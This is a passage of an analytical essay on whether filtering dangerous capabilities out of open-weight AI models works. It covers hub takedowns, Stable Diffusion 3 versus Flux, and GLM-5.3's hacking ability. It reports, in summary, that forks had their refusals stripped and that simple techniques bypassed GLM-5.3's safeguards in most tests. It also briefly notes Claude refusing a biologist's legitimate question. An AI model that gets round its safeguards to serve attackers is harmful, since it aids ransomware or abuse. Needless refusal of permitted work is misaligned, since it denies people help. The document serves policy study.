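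Hubs can check files across millions of models. In November 2026, a security researcher scanned all 3.27 million public models on Hugging Face for hidden malware and found five infected models, two of them advertised as uncensored (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*). The five had been downloaded 2,428 times before Hugging Face disabled them, and one copy was still available on Ollama. Restored capabilities are harder to detect. Malware leaves recognisable traces in a file, but somebody has to run a model to see what it can do. A fingerprint can identify a restored version only if that version is already known.

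Four of the developers in the study tried to keep other sites from copying their models. They filled the descriptions of 12 models with politically sensitive Chinese phrases, hoping that if another site copied the models, its censors would remove the copies.

### What Hugging Face prohibits and what it removes

Hugging Face has rules against many harmful uses but often leaves the files up. In July 2026, the watchdog AI Forensics found that seven of nine leading image tools on the site would undress a woman when plainly asked, and that only 3% of tools had any moderation (Stan, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, 2026). The group urged the company to moderate more strictly (ABC Color, *Hugging Face bajo la lupa*, 2026).

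Hugging Face handles language models for hacking just as unevenly. Its content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt or break into systems or to write malicious code. In early October 2026 it removed a fork of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. In November, Stokel-Walker (2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*) found that the same maker still had another GLM-5.3 fork on the site, modified to remove refusals and available to anyone who accepted some conditions. The maker claims this fork refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. The site also still hosted other people's forks that were described as built for offensive security, and the makers of one said it had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and kept the others.

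One possible reason is that the policy concerns what a model is designed for, which is easiest to judge from its name and description. A maker can then comply by deleting a few words from the model's page without changing the weights. In July, the site had more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored". Most have no stated criminal purpose, so the policy doesn't clearly cover them.

These forks removed the model's refusals but added no knowledge. Anthropic had found that GLM-5.3 could write a working attack on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts and, in a separate test, that it complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were gone. The ability to write such attacks was already in the official release, which Hugging Face has no reason to remove. Deleting a fork takes away a ready-made version that doesn't refuse, but anyone who can remove refusals can make another within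 minutes. A fork with a restored capability would take more work to replace, so removing it should help more.

### Who would do the policing

The chipmaker Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, which makes the site's policies harder to predict. Nvidia's chief executive promised that the site would remain open to models from every developer (Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*), but an open platform can still have strict or lax rules about forks. The US Justice Department has been asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of an important distribution point for AI (Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). On 4 December Nvidia was still aiming to close the deal in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes (2026), in *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*), although some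 coverage treats it as complete.

Enforcement would be easier because distribution is concentrated, which also worries competition officials. A few sites host most of the files and, as the surveys of uncensored language models showed, a few repackagers supply most of the downloads.

Companies that run models for other people could also restrict access to restored versions. Wang and colleagues found that two such services offered 3,930 of the prohibited image models, nearly all of them through one company, Runware. Customers can use these models without downloading anything, but because the models run on the company's computers, the company can inspect requests and pictures or stop offering a model to everyone at once, as the developer of a closed model can. Neither service discloses how often people use these models.

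Some makers also depend on payment sites. Nearly all of the 668 listings in one network, spread across three hubs, linked to the same order form and price list for new adapters, and to a document showing 914 completed commissions. A payment company could disrupt a business like this even if every hub kept its files, but that would not affect the larger number of people who share their work for free.

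### The case for hosting uncensored models

Defenders of hosting argue that you can tell little about what a person will do with a model from its lack of refusals. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that it turns a model into "an answering machine". He maintains that most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*. He has an obvious interest in making that claim, and no survey of users confirms it. But 10a Labs and Lin et al. each classed only a minority of the programs built on uncensored models as malicious.

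Even some critics accept part of this argument. The security expert Alan Woodward thinks free distribution creates obvious risks and says uncensored models naturally attract criminals, but he also considers them effective tools for professionals who investigate software flaws. A defender who wants to know whether a flaw is dangerous may need a model that will try to exploit it. The biologist had a similar need when Claude refused to answer a question about clinical samples.

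Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, replies that these benefits don't outweigh the risks, because nobody can control a model after its release. Andrew Arditi, whose research provided the basis for removing refusals, is torn. He would like researchers to look for ways to customise models without removing every safeguard.

The defence is stronger for some files than for others. A language model without refusals has many lawful uses, and deleting it would inconvenience many people in order to hinder the few who misuse it. Lawful uses are much harder to think of for a model that makes sexual pictures of one named woman without her consent, and hubs can remove such models without settling the argument about uncensored models in general. A model with restored knowledge of pathogens falls in between, since vaccine researchers could use it too. A hub could preserve most of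 the benefit for researchers by offering it only to people who show who they are and why they need it.

### When takedowns are likely to work

The argument that takedowns only move files elsewhere rests on cases where demand was high. After Runway withdrew version 1.5, other people uploaded copies within just over a week. CivArchive exists because enough people care about Civitai's models to save them. When demand is this high, somebody almost always has a copy and a reason to share it.

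But moving a file makes it harder to find. A visitor who searches Civitai for an actor's name and finds nothing has to learn that another site exists, search it and work out which of its links still work. In the piracy research that Kamachee and colleagues cite, a similar obstacle changed what many people did. In the earlier example, too, most of the people who wanted the restored version stayed with the official model because switching had become slightly harder. A takedown can have a similar effect even if the file survives somewhere. The effect would be smaller if a similar file stays on the original site, as happened with the hacking models.

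Takedowns should work best against files that few people want, because repackagers convert models that are in demand, and archivists copy models that are popular or that they expect a hub to delete. If somebody uploaded a model with restored pathogen knowledge and 20 people downloaded it in the first month, there might be no other public copy when the hub removed it. A developer's removal of this kind of capability is also the most likely to last, so the two measures would reinforce each other.

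A hub can stop a restored version from spreading only if it finds the file in time. A fork with 20 downloads attracts no complaints, and its maker may give it a name that doesn't reveal what it is. Hugging Face would have to test new forks of filtered models for the missing knowledge. This is feasible if only a few official models are filtered, because uploaders usually declare which model a fork derives from, though a careful maker could leave that field blank. Hubs can keep a restored version away from people who browse, but they can do little to stop its maker from sending it privately to someone they know.

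## Whether users move to rival models that keep the capability

Someone who can't find a restored version of a filtered model may switch to another company's model that still has the capability. If a developer filters a model that 1,000 people use to make fake nudes, and all of them switch to a rival, misuse of the filtered model falls to zero but total misuse stays the same. If 600 switch and 400 give up, the developer sees the same drop, but the total number of people making fake nudes falls by only 400. The displacement rate is then 60%, which nobody can calculate from the filtered model's figures alone.

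Ordinary users also switch models, usually for reasons other than the removed capability. A developer can therefore lose most of its users without affecting misuse, as may have happened to Stability AI in 2024.

### Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a two-billion-parameter model, in June 2024. The company's Q&A page, *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium*, says that it was trained on filtered data to make harmful content harder to generate, and that it performed better than the larger SDXL. Users soon found that it drew people badly, especially people lying on grass. 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever* describes how pictures of mangled hands and women with upside-down bodies flooded the main Stable Diffusion forum. Fine-tuned versions of older models, free on Civitai, had largely solved such problems.

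Many users blamed the filter. One, quoted in *Ridiculed Stable Diffusion 3 release excels at AI-generated body horror* (2024), wrote that heavily censoring a model "also gets rid of human anatomy". PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* (2024) repeated this explanation, while Techzine called it speculation. These articles all draw on users' guesses and on what had happened to Stable Diffusion 2.0, so they are not independent evidence.

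The evidence that filtering caused the model's problems is much better for Stable Diffusion 2.0 than for Stable Diffusion 3. Stability AI said the 2.0 filter had removed too many pictures of people, and then loosened it. For Stable Diffusion 3, The Decoder reports only that the company admitted the launch had fallen short on quality, and that the model struggled with certain poses and with words that were rare in its training data. A strict filter could have made those poses rare too, since many pictures of people lying down are sexual, but they could also have been rare for other reasons.

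SDXL is evidence against the users' theory. Stability AI probably filtered its data to some degree too, but according to Techzine, SDXL Turbo, a fast version from November 2023, did not have these problems. So filtering doesn't have to ruin anatomy, although a stricter filter might. Other possible causes are Stable Diffusion 3's new internal design and the size of its Medium version, which was much smaller than the largest version planned, with eight billion weights. If Stability AI used the same filtered data for both sizes, comparing their pictures of people on grass would be an easy test. Good pictures from the larger model would show that the filter was not enough to cause the problem by itself.

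The licence also put people off. It allowed free use only for non-commercial purposes, and Civitai, the main site for sharing adapters, thought it might give Stability AI control over other models trained on pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 3. Within a week of the release, Civitai temporarily banned models based on Stable Diffusion 3, so adapter makers could no longer share their work for it there, even if they had no complaint about how it drew human bodies. In July, Stability AI made commercial use free for businesses with revenue of up to $1 million a year.

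Stability AI had little time to win users back before a rival appeared. On 1 August 2024, Black Forest Labs, a company founded by former Stability AI researchers, released the first Flux models, which generated images of people well. Hobbyists published adapters for Flux within weeks. By the end of 2024, Civitai hosted enough Flux adapters for Hawkins and colleagues to analyse them separately, including many for making deepfakes of particular people.

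People chose Flux for its better pictures, despite two drawbacks. The licence for FLUX.1 [dev], the version that hobbyists mostly built on, barred commercial use of the model, and by then Stable Diffusion 3's licence was more permissive in that respect. FLUX.1 [dev] also has 12 billion weights, six times as many as Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and needs a better graphics card.

### Who moved to Flux

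Nobody outside Black Forest Labs knows how much sexual material was in the data for the first Flux models, so this may not be a case of users leaving a filtered model for an unfiltered one. Users certainly added more, and Hawkins and colleagues found that sexual variants on Civitai were relatively more popular for Flux than for Stable Diffusion. People may have needed those variants because the official Flux was poor at nudity, though they also make sexual variants of models that can already draw it.

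Most makers of sexual models seem to have stayed with SDXL and its derivatives. About 8% of the prohibited or restricted models that Wang and colleagues found in 2026 were for FLUX.1. Among those with a declared base model, most were derived from SDXL. Makers who had spent a year building on SDXL's derivatives had no reason to start again with either new model.

The release of Stable Diffusion 3 probably displaced very little misuse, because few of the people who make sexual content had adopted it. Stability AI lost the general audience, and with it much of its influence over which model newcomers start with.

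### Why companies choose one open language model over another

Businesses give almost no weight to sexual content when choosing a language model. The House Homeland Security Committee and China Select Committee (2026) spent seven months examining why American companies adopt Chinese open-weight models, and their Republican chairs published the findings in November. The committees found that companies chose these models because they were low-cost, easy to customise and performed nearly as well as the best closed models.

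The committees looked closely at three companies. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes what they found:

| Company | Chinese models in use | Purpose or scale |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen | About 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summaries of 250,000 support cases and calls |
| DoorDash | 25 model families | At least $5,000 in computing and operating costs for each family |
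| Anysphere | A base model from Moonshot AI | The foundation of Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor |

Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing. Customers of all three companies mostly had no say in which model was used, and Cursor's users learned which model Composer 2 was built on only after an independent developer identified it.

Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports the committees' findings that Chinese models had 41% of the downloads on the leading site for open models over the previous year, and that the best American open-weight model came tenth in an independent ranking, behind six Chinese ones. The committee chairs want Washington to fund American alternatives, so they have a motive to stress how far behind those are. But other accounts of what companies want are similar. In *Companies kick the tires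 on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026), an executive at the software company SmartBear cites lower cost, faster responses and less dependence on a laboratory that might launch a competing product. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief on Chinese open-weight models, also ranks performance near the top of developers' considerations.

Companies that find a better model can often switch quickly. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could switch models for most of its other uses almost immediately. If a developer's filter made a model noticeably worse at customer support, companies using it for that purpose could leave within weeks.

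### Whether most users notice a missing capability

None of the reasons companies gave concerns hazardous capabilities. The popularity of gpt-oss also suggests that users don't choose models for these capabilities, although OpenAI may have removed too little biology for anyone to notice. Mark Montgomery, a security expert quoted in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), expects companies to ignore safety and security whenever a product costs less up front. If he is right, companies won't choose between models based on whether they have a dangerous capability.

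This evidence is indirect, since the committees were investigating dependence on China, not the effects of filtering. A better test would offer companies filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model at the same price and record which they kept after trying both on their own work. I expect nearly all companies outside medicine and biology would be indifferent to a virology filter.

Removing a capability probably affects mainstream adoption mainly by damaging other abilities, as it did with Stable Diffusion 2.0. The risk is greater when the unwanted capability is closely tied to useful ones. Virology is a small speciality for a language model, but finding flaws in software is part of ordinary programming. Removing the ability to attack software could easily make a model a worse programming assistant, which is one of the main uses companies buy models for.

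### GLM-5.3, a strong model with the capability left in

The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, trained its open-weight model GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, instead of removing that capability. It did this by letting the model practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of the closed models Fable 5 from Anthropic and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI. It scored lower than both on a test of building attacks that exploit real flaws.

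In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a study for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete attacks on its own and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64–100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this comparison, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations. According to the House investigation, as reported by Bot Mutiny, testers spent about $4,400 to cut the model's refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%.

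If an American developer now released an open-weight model about as capable as GLM-5.3 and managed to remove its knowledge of how to attack software, the removal would prevent very little, because criminals could use GLM-5.3 instead. Only a model clearly better than GLM-5.3 at building attacks would give them something they don't already have. Criminals have other options too. The House committees cite public reports that somebody who breached several large South Korean financial institutions in the autumn of 2026 used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

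Restraint can still be worthwhile for a developer that is ahead. If it removes a capability, misuse may eventually move to a rival, but the delay gives defenders time to repair software. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model able to build sophisticated attacks by itself. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3 arrived within five months. Britain's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models released from January to September 2025 were six to ten months behind closed models in cyber ability, and that the gap was narrower for later releases. Delaying fake nudes has no similar benefit, because potential victims can do little with a few extra months.

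### How to measure displacement

To measure displacement, researchers would need to know total misuse across all models before and after a filtered release, and how much that total usually grows after an unfiltered release.

An invented example shows why. Suppose people make 15,000 abusive images a month, 10,000 of them with one family of models. The developer then releases a filtered version. In the six months after earlier, unfiltered releases, misuse of every model family had grown by 40%. The expected figures in the table assume the same growth after this release.

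| Abusive images a month | Before | Expected after six months without a filter | Observed after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered family | 10,000 | 14,000 | 4,000 |
| All other models | 5,000 | 7,000 | 14,000 |
| Total | 15,000 | 21,000 | 18,000 |

The filter has prevented 3,000 images a month. Compared with what would have happened without it, misuse of the filtered family is down by 10,000 images a month and misuse of other models is up by 7,000, a displacement rate of 70%. Comparing totals from before and after the filter would wrongly suggest that it backfired, because the total has risen by 3,000.

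In real releases, a filtered model may also be better or worse than its predecessor at everything else, or have a different licence, as Stable Diffusion 3 did. With only a few major releases to compare, a single unusual one could distort the estimate of expected growth. The count also has to include older versions in the filtered model's family.

Cui and colleagues' 4chan data come closer to showing whether users switch models than the other studies of image misuse discussed so far, because they cover every model used on one board. But they span only 41 days, which is too short to compare misuse before and after a release. If researchers repeated the collection every month for two years, they could see whether a filtered release reduced total misuse on the board or only changed which models people used. They would still miss people who make images privately, and errors in identifying the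 models could be mistaken for users switching.

The two studies that compare more models don't measure total misuse. Kamachee and colleagues' counts for Stable Diffusion don't distinguish people who stopped from people who went back to an older version. Wang and colleagues recorded when people published specialised models and which base models they used. These records can show which base models those people moved to, but not how many abusive images anyone made.

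A 2025 rule change offers another chance to study switching. Stability AI prohibited the use of its models for sexually explicit content from 31 July, and Civitai removed the company's core models from its on-site generator the day before, according to Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025). Civitai's records could show whether people who had made explicit pictures with those models switched to others, made fewer pictures or left the site. Explicit pictures are mostly legal, and the change restricted access to the models rather than altering what they could do, but the records would still show how readily people switch when an alternative is easy to reach.

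### Acting alone or together

Critics argue that removal by a single developer is futile because users switch to rival models. Supporters answer that this is a reason for the leading developers to filter together, since users can only switch if someone still offers the capability. Both can be right, because the effect of each removal depends on what other developers have done.

Suppose 1,000 people want to make fake nudes. Each uses the best unfiltered model available, but gives up if that model is too poor or too awkward to install. All 1,000 would use the best model, 950 would settle for the second best, and 900 would settle for the third. Only 300 would use the fourth, which is old and difficult to run.

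| Developers that filter | People who continue | Prevented by the latest removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | – |
| Best model only | 950 | 50 |
| Best two | 900 | 50 |
| Best three | 300 | 600 |

The first developer to filter makes the full effort but prevents only 5% of the misuse. The third prevents 60%, but only because the first two have already filtered. Each developer would get more for its effort by waiting for the others, which is a reason to agree on filtering in advance. If the best model were far ahead, its developer could prevent most of the misuse alone for as long as the lead lasted.

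The 300 people in the example who continue are using a model that is already released. Joint filtering can stop open-weight models from becoming more useful for a given kind of misuse, but it can't reduce what people can do with the models they already have. An agreement on sexual video would need only a handful of companies, because Wan and a few other families dominate, but it would come after Wan's release. An agreement on software attacks would come after the release of GLM-5.3.

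A progress report from Thorn on companies' joint child safety promises lists eleven participants, including Stability AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Civitai. It does not list Alibaba, which makes Wan, or Black Forest Labs. Black Forest Labs, which had gained from Stability AI's troubles, still adopted a policy similar to Stability AI's later, filtering sexual material out of the data for FLUX.2.

Chinese developers would be harder to bring into an agreement about hacking. The House committees describe free distribution of models as a Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and Z.ai promoted GLM-5.3 partly for its ability to find vulnerabilities. But the committees also cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, which suggests that its support for open release has limits.

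Outside pressure can also lead companies to act at about the same time without agreeing to. After Civitai changed its rules under pressure from payment companies, its rival Tensor.Art temporarily restricted pornographic and celebrity models in response to similar demands. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that creators were running out of easy places to host their work. Payment companies have less power over developers such as Alibaba, which can give a model away and earn money elsewhere.
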